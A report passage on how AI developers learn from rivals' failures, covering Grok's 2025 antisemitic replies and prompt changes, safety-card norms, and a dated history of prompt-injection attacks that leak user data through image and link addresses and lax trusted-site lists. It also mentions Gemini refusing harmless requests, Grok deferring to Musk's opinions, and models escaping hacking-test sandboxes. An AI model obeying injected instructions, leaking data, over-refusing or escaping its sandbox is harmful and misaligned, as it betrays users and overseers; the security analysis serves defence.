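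It seems likely that the revived instructions triggered Grok's misbehavior and that something in the model made it susceptible. xAI ran experiments, whereas its critics were reasoning from their experience of other models. But xAI tested only its own system, so it could show which lines made Grok misbehave and not whether a better-trained model would have ignored them. Anyone with access to a rival model could test this, because the eleven instructions and many of the threads are public. Musk seems to have thought that better training would help, since he wrote in the 12 July post reproduced by Maginative that xAI's next foundation model, V7, "should be much better".

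### What the May remedies achieved

The rule about reviewing prompt changes did not prevent the July failure and probably could not have, because nobody edited the prompt on 7 July. An engineer changed code upstream of the prompt, and that change brought the old instructions with it. That month, members of Congress asked xAI in a *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) which checks it had put in place after May, and whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. xAI said that it tests each new model first on its own and then connected to the X bot, with the bot's prompt. The code change either skipped those tests or passed them, and the pre-release checks that xAI added afterwards suggest that it skipped them.

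xAI's monitoring worked a little better. The faulty code went live at 8 a.m. Warsaw time, and Polish users were soon getting obscene replies about their politics. xAI said it noticed the undesired replies on the morning of 8 July in California and began investigating at once. By then Grok had been running on the revived instructions through the night. xAI did not turn the replies off until mid-afternoon, more than seven hours after the Steinberg post. According to 80,000 Hours, its staff still did not know about the code change at that point. A team with a clear rule for such cases would probably have switched the bot off first and looked for the cause later.

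Reading Grok's prompt helped users detect the problem in February because it was the prompt Grok was using. In July, the published file was missing eleven instructions, so outsiders who compared it with Grok's behaviour blamed the "politically incorrect" line it did contain. PolitiFact and many others repeated this explanation. Publication therefore misled the public for about four days, until xAI gave a different explanation. One of the revived lines had been public since May, when xAI released a prompt that described Grok as "extremely skeptical", as Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. The same words were in the July set.

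xAI might have caught the fault within minutes if it had recorded the full text reaching the model in live use and automatically compared it with the approved prompt. The new "observability systems" that xAI mentioned may do something like this. Other developers need the same check, because several pieces of software assemble the text that most chatbots receive, and a reviewer who reads only the prompt file sees only part of it.

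xAI responded to each failure by addressing its particular cause. The company reversed an employee's edit in February, restricted edits in May, and cleaned up the code in July. By that autumn, any engineer could have listed the three causes from xAI's own statements, and that list may be more useful to a competitor than any one of the fixes.

### Grok 4 and the "MechaHitler" surname

xAI launched Grok 4 late on 9 July, the day after it had pulled the bot's replies. Within a week it was fixing two more persona problems. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the viral story about "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. And when users asked what it thought about something, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject in order to agree with them.

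xAI explained both on 15 July and handled both with new lines in the prompt. One required Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users had kept asking. Willison (2025) could quote all this because xAI had put the changes on GitHub. Publication was useful here in a way it had not been the week before, as it let outsiders see a fix and judge it.

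They could also see that it was one more edit to the prompt, the same kind of fix that had not lasted in February. xAI seems to have known this was not enough. By 13 July, according to The Decoder, it was saying that Grok's habit of consulting Musk was not the right policy for "a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

### Grok and Sydney compared

Sydney and Grok both copied their users' tone, but only Grok had been instructed to, and xAI had added two other instructions that removed some of its restraint. Sydney's hostility was also often directed at the user who had provoked it, whereas many of Grok's users were delighted with its replies and asked for more.

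The settings also differed. Bing talked privately with one person at a time, and its users had been admitted from a waiting list. Grok replied in public threads that anybody could start or join. In this it was much closer to Tay, which had been on the same site nine years earlier and had also lasted about 16 hours. Users were calling Grok "Tay 2.0" the same day. According to 80,000 Hours, the account that introduced the name MechaHitler had been posting for years about getting Tay back, so some of the people baiting Grok evidently remembered the earlier failure.

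Microsoft's remedy would have done little for Grok. Limiting chats to five exchanges does not help when the first or second reply is offensive, and a bot that reads its context from a public thread has no private history to clear. xAI could remove the instructions it blamed, but Microsoft did not have that option because, by its own account, no instruction had caused its problem.

xAI could therefore have used only a narrow part of Sydney's lesson, Microsoft's warning about tone. An xAI engineer who took that warning seriously would have hesitated to tell Grok to reflect a post's tone, and would have tested the instruction on hostile threads before releasing it. xAI should have done this when it first wrote the instruction, some time before July.

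xAI had dropped these instructions by July 2025 without saying why. If it dropped them because Grok was copying hostile users, it had already learned this lesson, from Microsoft or from its own tests, but the instructions came back because they were still in the code. If it dropped them for another reason, such as style, the people who wrote the prompts may never have learned the lesson. Microsoft's posts on Sydney could have helped only in the second case, because they contain nothing about old instructions coming back.

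Another part of Sydney's history is closer to Grok 4's failure. Bing's chatbot became hostile to Marvin von Hagen after reading about him online. Any chatbot that can search the web will eventually read about itself, possibly including accounts of its worst behavior. Microsoft did not list this among the causes of Sydney's behavior, so a rival could have learned it only from the exchanges that users posted. xAI learned it from the surname problem, 29 months after von Hagen's exchange. The company's fix is now on GitHub in plain English, where any developer of a chatbot that searches can copy it.

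## Failing to learn and choosing not to follow

xAI brought Grok's discarded instructions back by accident in July 2025, but somebody had written them on purpose. One of them told Grok that it was "maximally based", internet slang for stating unpopular opinions without apology. The person who wrote it may never have thought about Tay or Sydney, or may have known both stories well and wanted a less inhibited chatbot anyway.

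A developer fails to learn when it misses an available lesson or applies it badly. It chooses not to follow when it knows a lesson or an industry norm and deliberately acts otherwise. The difference matters because a better post-mortem can help a developer that hasn't heard of a problem, but will do little for one that knows about the problem and disagrees with everyone else about what to do.

### Telling the two apart

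Outsiders rarely see the decision itself, so they have to infer it from other evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests declining to follow | Suggests failing to learn | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer knew | It cited the earlier failure or signed up to the norm | Nobody there seems to have heard of it | One team may know what another doesn't |
| Its stated reason | It explained why it disagreed | It was surprised by the failure | People can invent reasons afterwards |
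| When it chose | It announced the choice before the failure | Nobody seems to have made a choice | A missed deadline can look like a decision |
| What it did next | It kept the practice | It changed the practice | A company may back down without changing its mind |

The best evidence that a developer chose not to follow others is a reason it gave publicly before anything went wrong, because that reason can't be an excuse made up afterwards. Cases where the developer said nothing are the hardest to interpret.

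Many cases are mixed. By 2025 OpenAI accepted that safeguards weaken in long chats, but it did not adopt Microsoft's tight limit on chat length. Or suppose that an engineer at Birch, the invented company from earlier, had proposed Alder's ten-exchange limit and the head of sales had refused because customers would complain. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a case in which nobody at Birch had read Alder's account. At a company in a hurry, nobody may even refuse the proposal, and it may just stay at the bottom of a list until the chatbot fails.

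### What Musk wanted from Grok

Around the time he founded xAI in 2023, before it had a chatbot, Musk talked of building "TruthGPT" and complained that developers were training AI to be politically correct, which he called another way of saying untruthful things (80,000 Hours). In 2025 he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and the "politically incorrect" line followed in early July (The Decoder). When the New York Times tested Grok again, the chatbot claimed that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016.

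So the choice came before the failure, and Musk had given his reason for it. xAI's next steps also suggest a choice, since it dropped a particular wording but kept the aim. It deleted the line from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic replies, but Grok 4's prompt still allowed "politically incorrect statements" if they were well supported (The Decoder). After the apology, xAI revised the instructions to tell Grok not to simply echo consensus views and to always assume bias in the media and on X (The Decoder).

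This is good evidence that xAI declined to follow its rivals' caution about politics, but not that it chose the outcome. The published line covered only substantiated claims, which do not include praise for Hitler, and xAI apologised for the incident.

Tay's failure showed that some users will work hard to make a public bot say the worst thing it can. Musk knew about Tay, since he joined X users in mourning its "resurrection" the day after the outburst. But a joke made afterwards doesn't show that anyone at xAI weighed the risk when writing the prompts. The company probably made its chatbot blunter on purpose and then failed to prepare for the people who would exploit it.

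Two former xAI employees have described a more deliberate attitude. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's summary of interviews in The Verge. If that is right, xAI knew the arguments for safeguards and rejected them. But both people were anonymous, and they described the company's general culture rather than any decision made in July 2025.

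### The missing documentation for Grok 4

A system card is a report in which a developer says what it tested a new model for, what it found, and what dangers remain. Developers usually publish one when they release a major model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one.

Researchers at rival companies objected within days. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek had done better, Futurism reported. He wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a report "reckless", according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). He wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

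Both men's employers stood to gain if xAI looked careless, but anyone could check that xAI had not published a card. The only reply came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He disputed the claim that xAI had done no safety testing and said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed or would be published.

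xAI knew about the norm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had joined other developers in promising to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Nolan also notes that it did not sign similar commitments at the White House in July 2023, but that means little, because xAI had only just announced its existence.

xAI's own plans also suggested it would follow the norm. In a draft framework that February, xAI (2025) said it intended to design "adequate safeguards" into Grok before general release. AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitors AI companies, reports in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI promised an updated version within three months but took six. The updated framework and the Grok 4 card both came out on 20 August, six weeks after the model's launch.

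xAI never argued that system cards were useless or harmful. It had accepted the norm and then published late, which looks more like a company putting speed first than one rejecting the practice. 80,000 Hours says that it released Grok 4 within about a week of its final training run and seemed to have only two dedicated safety researchers. Putting speed first is still a choice, but it is a different one from Musk's open disagreement about politics. It was also not unique to xAI. Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their cards, though Nolan notes that most leading developers had given out at least some safety information about their most powerful models.

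### What xAI published afterwards

The August framework contains unusually direct evidence that a rival's lesson reached xAI. In a passage on flattery, xAI (2025) warned that some production AI systems had shown excessive flattery, possibly because their developers had optimised directly for what people like. It cited OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode. That covers disclosure and notice, the first two steps of transfer. (xAI cited the shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, the one Willison had found thin.)

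The adoption was weaker. xAI measured flattery with a test developed by Anthropic researchers, in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, a user asks which element is missing from a list of those in sodium bicarbonate and guesses nitrogen. The score is the relative fall in the model's accuracy when users make such suggestions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.07 for Grok 4.

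xAI adopted the name of the problem and a respectable test for it, but the test did not cover the behaviour that caused ChatGPT's failure in April 2025. A model could resist every wrong guess about sodium bicarbonate and still endorse a user's anger or impulsive plans.

The card has a similar gap on xAI's own failure. It reports results for the web version of Grok 4 and the version sold to businesses, but none for the bot that replies to posts on X, where the July outburst happened. The main safeguard against deception and political bias was still a set of instructions in the system prompt. xAI found that these instructions reduced both, but the prompt had also been the source of the failures in February, May and July.

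The blog AI Lab Watch thought xAI's standards were far too low. xAI would release a model if it lied less than half the time on a test that presses models to contradict what they believe, and Grok 4 lied 43 per cent of the time. The blog also reports that Grok 4 still explained how to make sarin, a nerve agent, about a week after xAI claimed in the model card that it refused almost all harmful requests. It had stopped doing so by the time the critique appeared. This was one critic's informal check, but anyone who had read the card would expect Grok 4 to refuse at least that kind of request.

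xAI's later documents moved closer to industry practice. In December, xAI (2025) issued a new version of the framework that complied with California's frontier AI law and referred to testing practices from the Frontier Model Forum. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (xAI, 2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use, loss of control and harmful manipulation. By June 2026, xAI (2026) required evaluations before public release.

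The June framework also lists incident databases, which include other developers' failures, among the sources xAI may use to assess risks. The idea probably came from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose terms xAI adopted in the same document. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the code asks signatories to monitor outside sources, including incident databases. If so, European regulators did more than Grok's critics to get xAI to look at other companies' mistakes. Nothing public shows whether xAI's staff use the databases.

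xAI has been much clearer about rules it rejects. In late 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech (Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The judge declined to suspend the law for the time being, because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, The American Bazaar reported. In April 2026 xAI also challenged Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. With Grok 4's missing card, outsiders had to guess at xAI's reasons. In these lawsuits, its lawyers wrote them down.

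### When the industry's lesson is wrong

Following the industry can itself cause a failure. In February 2024 users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and it drew some of them as Black or Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators. Google had also wanted Gemini to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

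Critics had complained for years that image generators drew mostly white men when asked for, say, a chief executive. Google was probably correcting for that failure in Gemini, and it overcorrected. To people who already distrusted the industry's safeguards, Gemini was strong evidence that they were right. Musk was one of its loudest critics, but he had set out his aims for Grok the year before, so Gemini can at most have confirmed his view.

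Gemini's failure gives a developer a reasonable argument for not following others. Safeguards contain political judgements, such as which groups a chatbot may joke about and which newspapers it should trust, and the staff of a few companies make most of these judgements in private. Mistral, a French developer that ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison of companies, made a version of this argument in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It publishes its models so that customers can add their own controls, and it said that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk.

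A dissenter can also find things that other developers have overlooked. xAI devised a test for political bias that asks paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model then scores how much the two answers differ in tone, hedging or moral language, from 0 for no bias to 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36, which is not especially good, and xAI wrote the questions itself, but any developer could adopt the method, including one that disagrees with Musk's politics.

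This argument leaves much of what xAI did unjustified, because a company can reject its rivals' politics and still adopt their testing. Musk's wish for a blunter Grok explains the "politically incorrect" line, but not why xAI left old instructions in its code, released Grok 4 without a card, or failed to try the bot on hostile threads until after it had praised Hitler. Google could have caught Gemini's mistake by testing more historical prompts before launch, so that episode supports better testing at least as much as it supports fewer safeguards.

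xAI also failed by its own standard, since it conceded that a truth-seeking chatbot should not be looking up Musk's opinions.

A young company may have some excuse for not publishing system cards, which take time it doesn't have and may not make anyone safer. AI Lab Watch argues that no existing benchmark gives much evidence about whether a model would cause a catastrophe. But these reasons don't excuse skipping a few simulated conversations with trolls, which xAI ran within days once it had to.

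### Rivals that loosened their own rules

xAI is not the only developer to depart knowingly from a safety norm. Several leading companies have published frameworks that say which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their systems neared set danger levels. Some had made their commitments depend on what competitors do.

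In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for such a condition is that a company that pauses alone falls behind while its rivals continue, so the danger remains the same but there is one fewer careful developer at the frontier.

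The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If every company may relax its standards when another does, the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for all of them. Clauses like these do make one developer's conduct affect another's, but they spread the lower standard. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its views, so their verdict on the changes is partisan, though the changes themselves are documented.

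On the evidence in the table, a rewritten pledge is a much clearer case of choosing not to follow than Grok 4's missing card. The company must have known the original rule because it wrote it, and it changed the rule in writing before any disaster. A pledge that managers can quietly set aside would be harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body. If OpenAI's leaders used that power without disclosing it, outsiders might see only a release that went wrong.

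The norm can also change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the institute. xAI and Mistral were already seeking defence work, so they went from being exceptions to being typical without changing their approach.

A company can also decline to follow by being stricter than the customer or the market wants. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

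## The same failures at several developers, compared by date

Outsiders still disagree about why Sydney and Grok misbehaved, so it is hard to say which fixes a rival should have copied. Security flaws are easier to compare, because the researchers who find them usually record what was wrong, whom they told and when the company fixed it. Since 2023, researchers have found one such flaw in assistants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral and xAI. An attacker hides instructions in something the assistant reads, and the assistant sends the user's private data to the attacker.

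### How the leak works

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page or email it has to summarise as one continuous text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. Anyone who controls some of that text can add their own instructions, for instance in white letters on a white background. Willison named this "prompt injection".

The attacker then needs a way to get the stolen data out. To display a picture, a browser requests the picture's web address from the server that holds it, and that address can contain data. If hostile text gets the assistant to show a picture from the attacker's server, with some of the user's data in the address, the browser sends the data there without a click. A link also works if the user clicks on it.

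Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that any assistant is at risk of data theft if it can see private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, and the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove. Microsoft (2025) calls this kind of block deterministic, meaning that it holds whatever the model does. Training a model or filter to recognise hostile text only makes theft less likely.

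This lesson is easier to pass on than Sydney's because the symptom, the cause and a workable remedy fit into a few paragraphs, and none of them depends on how a company trained its model.

### Reports and fixes, 2023 to 2026

The flaw became public in two stages. In March, Willison (2023) linked to a demonstration in which a hostile web page turned Bing Chat into a "Social Engineer" that sought personal information and leaked it. On 14 April, Willison shared Roman Samoilenko's discovery that images displayed by ChatGPT could leak a user's chat data. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had privately reported the same method to Microsoft and OpenAI a few days earlier. The last column of the table shows the time from 14 April 2023 to each report.

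| Product | Reported | Made public | Response | Months after the first public case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | After the fix | Images blocked from most sites; 68 days | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | 14 April 2023 | "Won't fix"; partial fix after 8 months | 0 |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | After the fix | Images load only if the user clicks; 14 days | 3 |
| Azure AI Playground (Microsoft) | 24 July 2023 | After the fix | Image code altered so that it does not load; 51 days | 3 |
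| Google Bard | 19 September 2023 | November 2023 | Probably a filter on image addresses; 30 days at most | 5 |
| Writer | 29 November 2023 | 15 December 2023 | Denied a security problem, then fixed it; 19 days at most | 8 |
| Google NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | April 2024 | Fixed days after publication; 136 days | 8 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2024 | 26 August 2024 | Rated low severity, later patched; about 6 months | 9 |
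| Grok | By December 2024 | December 2024 | Reports closed as "Informational" | 20 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Patched; about 4 months | 21 |
| Grok | June 2026 | August 2026 | Still leaking on 20 August | 38 |

Companies did not fix the flaw faster as it became better known. Anthropic needed only two weeks in 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, and no later fix in the table was faster. Google fixed the flaw in Bard within a month. But it had still not fixed the same kind of flaw in NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about one's own documents, when Rehberger gave up waiting and published his report, Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024).

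Microsoft took longer to fix 365 Copilot in 2024 than Bing Chat in 2023. The later repair may have been harder, since the attack made the assistant search the victim's other emails and documents before leaking anything. The count of 68 days for Bing Chat may also be too high. It ends on 15 June, when Microsoft told Rehberger about the fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, but in a later post he dated the fix to May.

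Much of the variation depended on whether a company agreed that it had a problem. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* records that OpenAI's first decision was "won't fix". Microsoft reconsidered its low rating for 365 Copilot only after Rehberger showed that the attack could steal login codes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*. Writer, which sells a writing assistant to businesses, received a clear explanation and a video but replied that this was not a security issue, because real customer accounts could not reach any website. Willison took that as a sign of how much trouble people have understanding prompt injection, even after a clear explanation.

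xAI had less excuse for misunderstanding the flaw. Rehberger spent several weeks answering its questions about severity and impact, and the company then closed all his reports as "Informational", as Willison (2024) relates. By that time the flaw had been public for 20 months and at least six other companies had dealt with it in some form. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that a different team found a similar leak and told xAI in June, and that Grok was still giving up users' chats in late August.

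In all four cases, somebody had shown the company the flaw in its own product. The lesson had got out and the company had noticed it, so the delay came at the third step, adoption. OpenAI's refusal is also a clear case of a developer knowingly deciding not to act on a lesson, because OpenAI made the decision before the fix and told the person who had reported the flaw.

### Did the fixes spread?

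Rehberger hoped that Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat would shame OpenAI into making its own. OpenAI could have copied Microsoft's approach, which was to give the browser a list of sites from which it could load images. Anyone could read that list in their own browser. Anthropic published nothing comparable, but users could see its "Show Image" button. OpenAI still did not make its fix until six months after Microsoft's.

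In December 2023, OpenAI instead made the ChatGPT website check each image address with an OpenAI service that judged whether it was safe, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes. The service still approved some addresses on Rehberger's own test server and rejected others, for no reason he could see. The iPhone app did not have the check. Willison called it "a half-baked solution" and would have preferred a block on all images from outside sites.

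Other companies also used their own fixes. In Azure AI Playground, where customers try out models, Microsoft inserted a space into the code for an image so that it would not display, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. In January 2024, Amazon stopped its business assistant, Q, from showing any links. Willison noted that Microsoft's 365 chat apparently did the same. This is the closest these early fixes come to sharing an unusual feature, and nothing else suggests that Amazon got the idea from Microsoft.

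By 2024 the remedies had become more alike. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, blocked images from untrusted sites in its programming assistant that June. Mistral had locked down images in its chatbot by October, "as all chat interfaces should", Willison wrote. By then the flaw and its fix were well known among people who followed AI security, but both companies acted only after researchers had found the flaw in their products, which they could have avoided by learning from Bing Chat in 2023.

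Much of what developers learned about the flaw came from outsiders, so neither independent rediscovery nor transfer between developers describes what happened well. One outsider, Rehberger, reported the flaw to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and each company either fixed it or dismissed his report.

### Lists of trusted sites

A developer that allows images only from trusted sites has to choose those sites well. Google already had a list of allowed sites when Rehberger attacked Bard, and it blocked his first attempt. But the list included Google's own domains, where outsiders can run small programs, so he could collect the stolen data at a Google address. Google confirmed a fix without changing the list, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*.

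The same weakness has since appeared in at least five other products. The table uses the dates on which Willison wrote about them.

| Product | Made public | What the developer had trusted | Response | Months after Bard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Bard | 4 November 2023 | Google's own domains | Fixed before publication | 0 |
| Writer | 15 December 2023 | A large hosting service | Fixed by 18 December | 1 |
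| Salesforce Agentforce | 26 September 2025 | A domain whose registration had lapsed | List corrected, new check on outgoing links | 23 |
| Google Antigravity | 25 November 2025 | A site that records incoming requests | Google listed such leaks as "known issues" | 25 |
| Superhuman | 12 January 2026 | Google's domain for documents and forms | Fixed as a high priority | 26 |
| Claude Cowork | 14 January 2026 | Anthropic's own service for developers | Unknown | 26 |

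Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, came closest to repeating Bard's mistake. It too trusted a Google domain that outsiders could use to collect data, a problem Rehberger had described in detail more than two years before. The other mistakes were less similar to Bard's. Salesforce could not have learned from Bard that one of its own domains had lapsed, but routinely checking who else could receive data at each trusted address would have caught both problems.

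Alder and Birch, the invented companies from earlier, had much the same trouble when Birch copied a limit of ten exchanges without knowing why it worked. A list of trusted sites is just as easy to copy and just as easy to get wrong, because it only helps if no attacker can receive data at any address on it. We don't know whether Superhuman or Salesforce took the idea from another AI developer, but they probably did not need to, since web developers were using such lists long before chatbots.

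OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a list of trusted sites can fail because a trusted site may forward the visitor to an untrusted one. A very strict list also produces so many false alarms that people learn to click past the warnings.

### Checking the exact address

Under OpenAI's newer remedy, ChatGPT checks the whole address instead of just the site. It may load an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already encountered that exact address. The crawler is a program that records public web pages and has no access to anyone's chats, so an address that an attacker has filled with a user's data will normally be new to it. ChatGPT then either tries another site or warns the user.

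Rehberger dates this tightening to around August 2025 in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Anthropic introduced a similar rule in September 2025 with a tool that lets Claude fetch web pages. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in earlier searches and pages, but not addresses it had composed itself. Willison tried to make the consumer app leak data through the tool, but the rule stopped him.

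OpenAI and Anthropic therefore arrived at nearly the same principle within about a month of each other. Anthropic can't have taken it from OpenAI's written explanation, which came out the following January. Its engineers might have noticed the change in ChatGPT or heard about it privately, but a month is a short time to copy a safeguard and ship it in a new product. Both companies had been reading the same published attacks for two years, and those attacks depended on the model composing an address. That is probably enough to explain the similarity.

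The remaining weakness also passed from one company's product to the other's. Someone can still leak a little data without composing an address, because which existing pages an assistant opens can convey information. Rehberger described an early form of this problem in December 2023, when he examined ChatGPT's first fix. He says OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the technical paper that accompanied its January post.

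In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used a version of it against Claude. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer by leading Claude through links on pages it had already fetched. The report came almost 31 months after Rehberger's post and less than six months after OpenAI's paper. Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. If so, Anthropic knew about the problem but had not yet fixed it when Paul carried out the attack. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links found inside fetched pages.

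### Repeats within one company

The history looks worse when sorted by company. For each case, the next table gives the month the researcher reported it, if the researcher published that date, and otherwise the month the case became public.

| Company | First case | Later cases | Months from first to latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Bing Chat, April 2023 | Azure AI Playground, July 2023; 365 Copilot, January 2024, January 2025, June 2026 and August 2026; Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | 40 |
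| OpenAI | ChatGPT, April 2023 | Plugins, May 2023; Operator, February 2025 | 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude, July 2023 | iPhone app, December 2024; Claude Cowork, January 2026; Claude's web tool, July 2026 | 36 |
| Google | Bard, September 2023 | NotebookLM, December 2023; AI Studio, August 2024; Antigravity, November 2025 | 26 |
| xAI | Grok, December 2024 | Grok, June 2026 | 18 |

Some of these repeats came quickly. Rehberger reported the flaw in Azure AI Playground 39 days after Microsoft told him it had fixed Bing Chat, and in NotebookLM 46 days after Google confirmed the fix to Bard. Both companies' central security teams knew about the first case, but evidently not everyone building a product did.

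Rehberger thinks the same could happen at OpenAI. He praised its new address check but warned that some developers there might not know about it or use it, a problem he had often seen in his own security work. ChatGPT's macOS and iPhone apps lacked the first version of the check even after the website had it.

Microsoft says it handles these reports more broadly. In its 2025 account, it credits Rehberger with reporting the image leak and says it looked at the whole class of problem, for example by also blocking certain untrusted links. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers found three more ways to make 365 Copilot leak data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes EchoLeak, which Aim Labs reported in January 2025 and which needed only an email to the victim. In June 2026, researchers at Varonis disclosed three linked bugs that could have exposed emails, calendar entries and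 files after one click, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. In August 2026, according to Ars Technica, researchers described an attack that made Copilot reveal a password from a user's inbox.

Copilot Cowork is harder to defend. Microsoft's 2025 account gives the user's consent as the last safeguard. In Outlook, for example, Copilot may draft an email but the user has to send it. But in May 2026 Willison reported that Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could leak data by much the same route as in Bing Chat three years earlier. The exception probably seemed safe because the message never left the user's account.

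### A remedy that became more expensive

In 2023, chatbots could block pictures from unknown websites with little loss to users, since few people needed them. That makes the early delays difficult to excuse. This remedy is harder to apply to an assistant that is supposed to browse the web, read email and operate other programs, because sending information out is part of its work.

Companies have responded to this in different ways. OpenAI kept ordinary ChatGPT flexible and in 2026 offered a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the mode "has some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" and was for people at unusual risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, responded to one report in August 2025 by telling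 users to review each outside tool they connect and use only those that read trusted content. Google treated one image leak in Antigravity, its programming tool, as intended behaviour, according to the person who reported it.

These look more like product decisions than ignorance of the flaw, which Cursor called "a known issue". The developers with the most useful assistants would lose the most from the strict remedy, and leaving the flaw open has so far done little harm. The leaks in these tables were demonstrations by researchers, who generally warned the company first. Leaks staged on a researcher's own account rarely become major news, unlike the Sydney and Grok failures, which embarrassed their makers in front of millions of people.

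Microsoft has published work that competitors can use, including Spotlighting, a way of marking outside text so that a model can distinguish it from the user's request, and more than 370,000 attack prompts from a public contest. It also wrote a set of safer designs with other AI companies and research institutes. Spotlighting only makes attacks less likely to succeed, and Willison considers even blocking 99 per cent of attacks a failure in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent. The deterministic designs are stronger, but they apply only to particular situations, and adopting one may limit what a company's assistant can do.

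### Developers that do not appear

These tables would omit a company that read about Bing Chat in 2023 and blocked outside images before launch, as well as one whose product no researcher had attacked. Rehberger tends to test popular tools, and in August 2025 he published a report on a different case every day, so his choice of targets affects which companies look careless. Microsoft has the longest row in the last table partly because it has put assistants into so many products.

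The number of assistants also grew greatly over the period, so researchers could have found more cases each year even if most new assistants had avoided the flaw. By the summer of 2026 Willison had tagged 45 posts on his blog with "exfiltration-attacks", including some talks and general articles. The blog has no list of assistants that withstood the same attacks.

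## How one 2026 disclosure led other developers to find the same failure

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that a failure at OpenAI had led it to search its records, and that it had found three incidents of its own. Google never said whether it limited the length of Bard's chats because of Sydney, so that connection is still a guess.

In the spring and summer of 2026, models from four developers got online during hacking tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Developers run these tests to measure how well a new model can hack, usually with some of its safeguards switched off to see its full ability. A common format is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Most such tests run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no route to the internet.

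### Two days from OpenAI to Anthropic

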